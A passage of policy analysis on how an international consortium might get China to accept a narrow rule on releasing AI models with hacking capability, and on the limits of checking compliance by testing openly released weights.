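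Smaller rewards could still be enough to persuade China to follow a narrow rule. The consortium could warn Chinese companies about flaws that its models had found in their software. European regulators could accept Chinese test results, which would spare developers from testing twice for a market they already want. China would also benefit directly if fewer criminals had good hacking models, although the consortium's restraint would provide much of that benefit even if China did nothing.

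Compliance is easier to check for AI models than for chips, at least when the models are openly released. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, the consortium can download them and run its secret tests without the company's permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. Moonshot need not prove what it removed from its training data, because outsiders can test the resulting model.

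Outsiders can check an openly released model by downloading its weights, but by then other people have downloaded them too, so the check can show that China broke a promise without reversing the release. It also doesn't cover a model that a company sends privately to a foreign army or keeps for its own government. Outsiders can often only estimate training compute, so they would struggle to enforce a compute threshold that a model had narrowly crossed.

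The consortium could reduce the damage by asking for access to a model a few weeks before its release. China would probably want the same access to American models. Most of the best ones are closed, so American companies would have to give Chinese testers access that they do not give the public, while Washington is accusing Chinese companies of copying those models from their outputs.
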